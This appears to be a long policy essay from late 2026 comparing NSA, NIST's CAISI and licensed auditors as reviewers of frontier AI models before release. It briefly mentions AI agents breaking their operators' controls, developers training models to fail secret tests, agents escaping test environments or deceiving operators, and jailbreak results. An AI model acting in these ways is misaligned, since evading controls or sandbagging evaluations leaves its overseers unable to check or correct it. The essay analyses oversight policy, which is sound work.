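The Pentagon, NSA's parent department, is also in a legal fight with Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. NSA obtained exceptions and kept using Anthropic's Mythos. But if NSA reported unfavorably on Anthropic's next model, the company could reasonably wonder whether the lawsuit had influenced the report.

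### The American AI Security Act

Under the June order, a developer can decline to show NSA anything. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" for the executive branch unless Congress acts. The executive branch went further than he thought it could with the export-control letter nine days later, but its legal authority to do so was doubtful, and a statute could remove that doubt.

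Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a measure in the House on November 10. In June 2025, Gottheimer was the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee for NSA and cyber issues, and he introduced a bill directing NSA to write a security playbook for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2025).

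The new bill, the American AI Security Act, goes much further. As MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

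NSA would then have 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review could be extended once, for another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway.

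Companies would have to follow NSA's recommendations before selling their models, so the recommendations would in effect be orders. NSA would do the testing and make most of the decisions, and the Commerce rules would give those decisions legal force. Gottheimer says the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the deadline supports his claim, because officials could not block a model by never finishing their review.

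The deadline also means that the models NSA finds hardest to assess are the most likely to be released without a finding. Rajeev Gupta of the cyber insurer Cowbell told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to keep up with the technology. A developer could make release without a finding more likely by answering NSA's questions slowly. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must wait 30 days, but if the antitrust agencies ask for more information, the companies generally can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have supplied it. The Commerce regulations would need a similar way to pause the deadline.

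They would also need a careful definition of "substantial" modification. Developers update their models constantly, so a broad definition would require NSA to review too many routine updates. With a narrow one, a developer could considerably improve a model's hacking ability under an old approval.

The case for NSA is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which the bill also covers. NSA's experience breaking into networks does not help it judge whether a model can teach a person to grow a pathogen. It would have to borrow specialists from elsewhere in government, such as the Energy Department's national laboratories, and would mostly coordinate tests run by others.

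The House referred the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Gottheimer's party will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also relays a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. President Trump could veto the bill if it passed.

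### A precedent in which private laboratories test

NSA would not have to test every model itself. In 1997 it founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) with NIST to organize independent evaluations of commercial security products. NSA now runs the program.

A company that wants to sell a firewall to the military starts from a protection profile, a public document that lists what a firewall must do and how a tester should check each item. Government experts, companies and laboratories write these profiles together. The company hires a private, NIST-accredited laboratory to test the firewall and write up the evidence. NIAP's validators check the laboratory's work. If they accept it, NIAP issues a certificate and adds the product to a public list.

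Federal policy requires agencies to choose from that list when they buy such products for national security systems, so vendors who want the business can't easily skip the test. The program is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard under which about thirty countries recognize one another's certificates.

For AI models, NSA could approve the requirements and check the testers, while private laboratories with cleared staff did most of the testing. This would answer much of Gupta's worry about staffing and reduce the number of unreleased models an intelligence agency had to hold.

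The precedent has weaknesses. The evaluations usually take months, far longer than the bill allows. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2006 that agencies had trouble finding evaluated products that met their needs and that NIAP was losing validators. A certificate also doesn't mean a product has no serious flaws. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one in October 2002, and the following August the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It is also easier to specify what a firewall must do than to define how good at hacking a model must be before it is dangerous.

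### Flaws that NSA would find first

When a model finds a previously unknown software flaw, the NSA staff who defend networks want the software's maker to fix it, while those who run offensive operations may want to keep it secret and use it. If NSA tested every powerful model before release, it would often face this choice before the maker knew about the flaw.

NSA's reported use of Mythos shows why this worries critics. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency used the model first on its own systems and then on Microsoft's software before it started exploring offensive operations. Anthropic placed about six engineers inside NSA to help with the offensive work, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Nobody outside seems to know whether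 the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but the work they describe is an ordinary part of NSA's job.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat that NSA runs, with a proposal to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw then have five business days to agree or object. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how useful it would be for intelligence.

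If the agencies cannot agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the CIA. An agency that loses can appeal within the National Security Council's system, and each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 on the first public count, which showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of those had already been through the process in earlier years. The count left out the flaws the agencies kept, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies disclosed most of the flaws they had.

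The charter also lets nondisclosure agreements with companies limit what the government may reveal. Unless it is carefully drafted, an agreement that protects a developer's model during a release review could also stop officials from telling another company about a vulnerability in its software.

The best-known failure involved an NSA exploit for Windows called EternalBlue, which the agency used for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of a theft, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries, including computers at British hospitals, many of which had not installed the patch.

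NSA's supporters can reply that the agency will have these models whether or not it reviews them. It was among the first 40 or so organizations to receive Mythos. That is true, but if NSA has a model during the 30 days before the trusted partners get it, the agency could find a flaw in a hospital's software before the hospital's suppliers could start looking.

NSA's supporters can also argue that AI makes it less worthwhile to keep software flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organization, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed roughly 6 percent of such flaws in a year. An agency that kept a flaw secret could therefore usually expect it to stay secret for a long time. Anthropic estimates that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to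 24 months, according to The Decoder. If so, other people will find the same flaws much sooner, and NSA should disclose more of them. But the agency could also decide to use them quickly.

It would be better for Congress or the president to require NSA to report every flaw it finds during a release review to the software's maker and the Treasury-led clearinghouse, with no option to withhold flaws through the equities process. Someone outside NSA would have to check the logs. If NSA ran the model on its own classified networks, the developer could not see the flaws found. Those networks are one of the agency's advantages as a reviewer, but using them would make it harder to supervise.

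A stricter option is to move NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency, as a review group appointed by President Obama recommended in December 2013. NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, though it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NSA has damaged a civilian standard before. Encryption needs random numbers that attackers cannot predict. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from NSA.

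The method uses two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which were printed in the standard. Points on the curve can be added under a fixed rule, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. The multiplication is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator derives a secret number *r* from its internal state. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *rQ* and uses the x-coordinate of *rP* as its next state.

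If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they can recover the point *rQ* from the output by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying *rQ* by *d* then gives them the generator's next state, since *d*(*rQ*) = *rP*, and they can predict all its later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed in 2007 that the design allowed this, although they could not tell whether anyone had the number. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST advised people to stop using the method. Reuters then reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a backdoor in the product. NIST later removed the method from its standard.

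NSA lost control of the weakness. In December 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the firewalls' *Q* with one of their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

NSA has also secretly strengthened a standard. In the 1970s it worked with IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, whose design resisted a powerful attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. But NSA also favored a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. Outsiders distrusted the design for years and had no way to learn that part of it was sound.

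NSA could set the threshold low to get early access to more models, though it couldn't plant a backdoor in a model that way. Outsiders would have no way to tell if the threshold had been set low for this reason, because the new benchmark is classified. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the design.

### What classification protects and what it costs

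Some of the benchmark has to stay secret. If NSA bases the test tasks on its own operations, publishing the tasks would reveal which flaws it exploits and how it gets into foreign networks. If officials chose a threshold score because no foreign service could yet match it, publishing even that score could reveal what they believe about those services' abilities.

Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, or stop improving it just below the passing score. This risk is minor while the program is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid review can stay out, but it would be serious under Gottheimer's bill.

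Because of the secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether their model is covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients. A company planning a March release needs to know by January whether to leave a month for the government. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally can on a federal standard.

Mistakes in classified tests are also harder to find. If a faulty task rejected correct answers, every model would look safer than it was, and only people with clearances could notice. The United States can share secrets with close allies, but a French or Japanese regulator can't base rules on a threshold it isn't allowed to read. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer may worry its own government by submitting a model to an American spy agency. The Common Criteria avoided many of these problems because its requirements are public.

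NSA could make most of the benchmark public without helping attackers, as long as it kept the test questions secret. It could publish the skills it tests for, such as finding unknown flaws, writing working exploits and moving through a defended network. If the review ever covers safeguards, NSA could also publish the ones it expects.

NSA could publish most of its testing methods, including how many attempts a model gets, what tools it has, how much human help it receives and how testers score it. The test tasks should stay secret while they are in use. NSA could release old tasks after software makers have fixed the flaws they rely on, unless a task would reveal an operation.

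The threshold is harder to disclose. NSA could describe it in words, for example as the ability to take over a typical company's network without human help, and keep the exact score and the mix of tasks classified. A developer could then run its own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether its model meets the threshold. NSA would also keep secret any comparison with a particular foreign service's capabilities.

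Developers need the full results, including the classified parts if they have cleared staff, because they can't repair safeguards if they know only the verdict. The public could learn that a review took place, whether the model crossed the threshold and what the developer changed. Details of unpatched flaws would have to stay secret until the flaws were patched. Announcing that a model had crossed the threshold might show thieves which one was worth stealing, but Anthropic had already publicly described what Mythos could do. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes test results for frontier models, and CAISI used to.

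The June order's text may limit what officials can say about the tests, but it does not stop them from publishing the framework.

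## The case for NIST and its AI testing center

NIST's supporters want it to write the criteria for release review and CAISI, its AI testing center, to run the tests. NIST routinely publishes its methods, while NSA would have to change its habits to publish most of a cyber benchmark. Neither NIST nor CAISI can block a product, which supporters consider a strength.

NIST's work on face recognition shows what the agency can do without that power. Companies voluntarily submit their software, and NIST tests it on images the companies have never seen, so they can't tune a product to the test. In 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Developers have kept submitting software since, partly because buyers read the results. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology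 Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

People also tell more to a tester that cannot punish them. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, because NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. A developer has a similar reason to show CAISI a weak safeguard that it might hide from a regulator. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

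But CAISI is less separate from enforcement than NASA is. The commerce secretary oversees both NIST and BIS, the bureau whose license requirement shut down Fable 5. A developer that shows CAISI a jailbreak must expect the secretary to hear about it, and no statute stops him from acting on that information.

Even so, CAISI has a good standing with industry. In early June OpenAI asked for the center to be given more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the center's testing, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Companies may prefer a tester that can't block their releases. CAISI has also worked well with foreign institutes. In late 2024 it and UK AISI jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release, and published a report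 on each.

### How NIST guidance and international standards are made

NIST writes most of its guidance itself. Its staff publish a draft, anyone may comment for a month or more, and the staff decide what to change. NIST published an annotated outline for its *Measurement Guide for Information Security* in November 2022 (NIST, 2022), the full draft in January 2024 (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), and the final version that December, about two years after the outline.

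NIST takes longer on less urgent documents. In January 2024 it asked for ideas on revising its security handbook for executives, and in October 2026 it published a draft of the first revision in 20 years, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026).

NIST can also work quickly. In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers AI agents that break their operators' controls without being told to. It contains ten voluntary practices, from monitoring agents to notifying the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents only that summer, and the agencies issued the document as version 1.0, not as a draft for comment.

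Committees write consensus standards. The international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which is run jointly by ISO and IEC, two standards organizations in Geneva. Each country sends experts through its national standards body and has one vote. A near-final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

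Unlike a NIST guide, a consensus standard lets companies sell in many countries after meeting one set of requirements, and a 1995 law requires American agencies to use such standards where practical. But China also votes in SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, so American officials could hardly ask the committee to decide what level of hacking ability in a model should concern them.

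The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, wouldn't help them much either. It covers how an organization manages its AI work, and an auditor can certify a company without finding out whether its model can break into a network. In a 2026 report on judging AI standards, NIST listed testing methods and metrics among the urgent needs. Existing AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

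### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST guidance most often becomes binding through federal purchasing rules. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) cites SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, as an example. Contractors must apply it under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use.

A contract can extend the requirement to other organizations. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171, and to impose the same requirement on subcontractors that handle that information.

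A statute can also refer to a standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defense against some lawsuits if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't require companies to use a framework, but the defense gives them a good reason to.

Federal purchasing rules could cover AI models in the same way. If agencies could buy only models that had gone through a NIST evaluation, most large American developers would probably take part, since they want government customers. But the rule would apply only when an agency buys a model, which may be months after its public release. To delay the release itself, Congress would have to pass a law on model releases that refers to the NIST criteria.

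### The Cryptographic Module Validation Program

NIST has tried this arrangement longest in its Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which it has run with Canada since 1995. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as the chip in a secure disk drive. The program's current standard, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its requirements from an ISO/IEC standard, and NIST adjusts the details in separate publications.

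An accredited private laboratory does the testing and government reviewers check its report, as in NSA's program for commercial security products. The reviewers send comments and the laboratory answers, sometimes after more tests, until the reviewers have no more objections. The CMVP then issues a certificate. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains the stages, so a customer can see whether a delay lies with the laboratory or the government.

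Federal agencies, as buyers, must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information, and NIST treats encryption from unvalidated modules as providing no protection.

The program has had long queues. NIST opened it to the new standard in September 2020, and by February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then offered interim certificates to modules that had been waiting since before January 2024. Its reviewers checked these modules less rigorously, and the certificates lasted two years instead of the usual five, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by the testing laboratory atsec.

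ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the wait before review at close to two years, the full process at 18 to 30 months and the cost at $200,000 or more. The wait seems to have shortened since. The list of modules in process fell from 295 on June 28, 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), to 182 on November 24, according to NIST's *Modules in Process List* (2026).

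The security company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, after laboratory testing, as Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. Six months later, the CMVP had sent comments and was reviewing the laboratory's answers. That is much faster than two years, but some others waited longer, including four storage products from the chipmaker SK hynix that had been waiting for a reviewer since 2025.

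An AI review could easily repeat these delays. The worst ones came after the private laboratories had finished their work, when too few government reviewers had to read too many reports. CAISI would therefore need a large staff of its own even if it used private testers. NIST is trying to automate more of the CMVP and published a draft guide on the subject in April (NIST, 2026).

A certificate also covers only one version of a module. When the maker fixes a flaw, an agency may have to choose between fixed software still awaiting a certificate and certified software with a known flaw. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than most makers of encryption chips change their products. A review of AI models would need a quick route for fixes to safeguards, so that no developer has to leave a jailbreak unfixed while it waits for approval.

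Encryption is also easier to test than AI models. A laboratory can give an encryption module an input with a known correct output and check the result, but there is no known correct answer for how dangerous a model is. NIST could draw on decades of agreement among cryptographers when it wrote its encryption standard, while CAISI has a few years of disputed experiments.

### CAISI's record

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five companies as all the major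 American developers, but that leaves out Meta.

The department's total doesn't show how many of the assessments dealt with cyberattacks or changed a release. Some of the published assessments were useful, and they covered safeguards, which the June order's threshold leaves out. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

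CAISI did all this on very little money. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million a year from a two-year federal loan and concludes that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million.

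CAISI's lack of money may be affecting its results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable describe several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. If it did find fewer, lack of money is a more likely explanation than lack of skill, because it has good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

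The center's political position got worse during 2026. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was feuding with. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST has been acting head since.

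In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while they carried out Trump's executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

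Even after the August framework, CAISI published only general guidance, such as the October document on incidents. The guidance covered how the government wanted developers to monitor their agents, but the public could no longer see test results for any particular model.

CAISI had little influence on the Fable 5 decision, although it tested the model a few days before the shutdown and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. Its staff were later asked to report informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials there might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. The second group has a point, since the center was independent within NIST in June and still had little influence.

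### The November draft on uplift

On November 24, CAISI published a draft on evaluating uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft, SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027.

The draft would standardize the evaluation of uplift, which was at the center of the June dispute over Fable 5. Two laboratories can easily reach different answers about the same model if one compares its users with people who have only a search engine and the other compares them with people who have last year's best model. They also need to agree on how skilled the participants should be and what counts as success. With a common method, a government tester could at least repeat a developer's study to check the result.

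In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on an earlier CAISI draft about automated benchmarks. The draft covers how testers choose an objective, run the evaluation and report the results. Both documents are voluntary and deal with method. Even if every developer followed them, someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

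### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorize CAISI in statute for the first time. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 with minor changes. Like Gottheimer's bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

Under the text as introduced, CAISI would stay in NIST and make voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests. Within 180 days, the director would have to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" that names the capabilities involved. This public definition of a dangerous model might not match NSA's classified threshold. The director would also take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

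The bill bars every level of government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave CAISI. This would protect a developer that discloses a jailbreak to CAISI from having BIS act on the disclosure. But it could also stop CAISI from passing unfavorable findings to an agency with the power to delay a release. Officials might argue that their own testers' results are not information from the developer, and a judge would have to decide. Congress should settle this in the bill's text. It could protect what a company volunteers and still let agencies use the government's own test results.

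The bill would allow CAISI's director to publish evaluations but would not require it, and the director would need a developer's consent to reveal anything the developer had shared. The White House could therefore repeat the instruction it gave in June. The bill would not protect the director's job either, since the commerce secretary appoints the director and the bill sets no fixed term.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 special hires, who can be paid up to the vice president's salary. That is high pay for a civil servant but modest for someone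 OpenAI wants to hire. The section expires after five years.

In February, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced a bill with similar aims. It would authorize CAISI to promote voluntary standards and would create testing facilities with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Young's office, 2026).

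### A different home or a different job

Some members of Congress want to take CAISI out of NIST. Obernolte's bill would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study the idea. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make CAISI a separate office in the Commerce Department with $100 million a year and have it license the private auditors of AI companies. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department.

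Energy is a more plausible home for CAISI than State or the War Department. Its laboratories have supercomputers and staff who already work on weapons secrets. State has diplomatic expertise but little experience testing software, and a move to the War Department would put the center in the same department as NSA, with the same conflicts of interest. Any move would also make CAISI less attractive to foreign institutes and companies, which trust NIST partly because it has spent a century measuring things and has no other business with them.

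Cantwell instead proposed changing NIST's job. Her six-point framework, published October 7, would have NIST write safety standards for frontier models. The standards would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and AI agents that escape their test environments. They would also apply to open-source models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Trump's August framework reportedly exempts open models.

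MeriTalk reports that government and private experts would test covered models continuously, and that independent auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. A committee aide told Roll Call that biological and nuclear tests might need national security experts, while private testers might suit other questions, such as whether an agent deceives its operators.

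The framework has no legislative text and doesn't name an enforcer. The aide mentioned possible civil or criminal penalties and left the rest to negotiation. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her party will control the Senate from January, so she may soon be able to write the bill. Of the current proposals for NIST, hers is the closest to the CMVP. In both, NIST writes the requirements, others do much of the testing, and the obligation to comply comes from outside NIST.

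### Can NIST do the job?

Transformer's main objection to CAISI is that it has no binding authority. This is true, so CAISI can't run a release review alone, but a review could still use NIST criteria and CAISI tests. The CMVP has no power over companies that stay out, yet large suppliers join because federal buyers need its certificates. Congress could likewise require developers to pass an evaluation under NIST criteria and have another agency enforce the requirement. Until it does, CAISI can test only the models that developers choose to submit, and the developer with the weakest safeguards has the most reason not to submit.

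Obernolte's doubling of the center's funding would help, but probably less than the size of the increase suggests. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, a little better. That is not enough for mandatory reviews with a 30-day limit, especially if several developers submit models in the same month. A budget of $100 million would be slightly larger than that of UK AISI, which does not have to run mandatory reviews.

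Slow standard-setting is less of a problem if Congress sets the requirement and NIST sets the criteria. A statute can require developers to meet NIST's current criteria, and NIST can then replace the test tasks every few months while changing the basic method every few years. It already adjusts FIPS 140-3 through separate publications. Developers would complain, with some justification, about changing criteria, and NIST should notify them before each change. It should not send the criteria to SC 42 first, because that process would take three years, which is longer than most models stay on the market.

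The Commerce Department's mission is a harder problem to solve, because the department exists to promote economic growth and a delayed release costs an American company money. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI dominates. The results may well have been right, but he would have had much less reason to publicize a report that embarrassed OpenAI.

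No other department is free of such interests. The Pentagon buys the models that NSA would judge, and the Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. NIST's best protection has been publication, because outsiders can check a published test and notice when an unwelcome one is not published. The White House removed that protection in June by issuing an instruction to CAISI, which had no statutory basis. If Congress wants CAISI to test models for a release review, it should require the center to publish an unclassified summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date, omitting unpatched flaws and classified details.

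## The case for a regulator that licenses auditors

In June 2026 the government could only ask OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it had to use a law written for exports to stop Anthropic's models. Supporters of a regulator want Congress to give one office the power to demand evidence from every frontier developer and to stop a release. Private auditors licensed by the government would do most of the checking.

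Supporters of a licensing regulator mainly argue that voluntary review fails when it matters most, because developers with weak safeguards are the most likely to decline it. A company that waits 30 days for a review may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. If the law makes every company wait, each is less likely to lose customers this way.

A single regulator would also be easier to hold responsible than the several departments involved in the Fable 5 shutdown, none of which had to defend it in court.

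The plan relies on private auditors because CAISI lacks the money to hire enough testers, whereas an auditing firm can pay market rates and charge the developer. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this arrangement draws on the industry's specialists while Commerce sets the licensing criteria.

### Who the Frontier Act covers

The most detailed version of the plan is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, a developer's duties depend on the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

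| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; have an outsider check each year that it did; register with the government |
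| Very large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The "single incident" requirement could exclude some large cyberattacks. If criminals used a model to attack a thousand hospitals and each lost $2 million, a lawyer could argue that each attack was a separate incident that fell below the $1 billion threshold.

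The definition excludes information that people can get in similar form from sources other than AI models. Anthropic's defense in June, that other companies' models could do what Fable had done, would probably be weaker under this definition.

The bill covers open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts. But it doesn't cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, however good they are at hacking. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a dangerous model, so officials are more likely to need to lower the threshold than to raise it.

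### How auditors would get a license

The bill puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the system. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, whose post appears only in the bill's list of definitions. The only funding the bill authorizes is fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave CAISI a part in licensing, but the July text doesn't mention CAISI, NIST, NSA or CISA. It also doesn't provide for fixing the software flaws that a model finds.

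The auditors are called independent verification organizations. To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will get developers to correct problems, and who will do the work. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

The under secretary must revoke an auditor's license if the auditor loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. An auditor also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

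Auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily disagree, since the bill doesn't say how to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a blackout. The developer would set the risk thresholds in its own plan, although the under secretary would write minimum requirements for such plans.

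In a letter to the Senate on September 16, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for mandatory independent audits. The Frontier Act would require those audits, but it would only partly meet the demand for government-set standards, because developers and auditors would fill in most of the standard themselves.

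### After an assessment

At least every six months, a licensed auditor would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the auditor would then have a week to say whether that is enough. The developer would also have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

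Refusing to cooperate with these steps could cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor finds a serious weakness that doesn't threaten imminent catastrophe, the developer can publish the criticism and continue selling the model.

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have the power to make companies close such gaps earlier. The lack of this power is the bill's most important weakness, and Congress could fix it by letting the under secretary order specific repairs, subject to appeal.

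### Emergency orders

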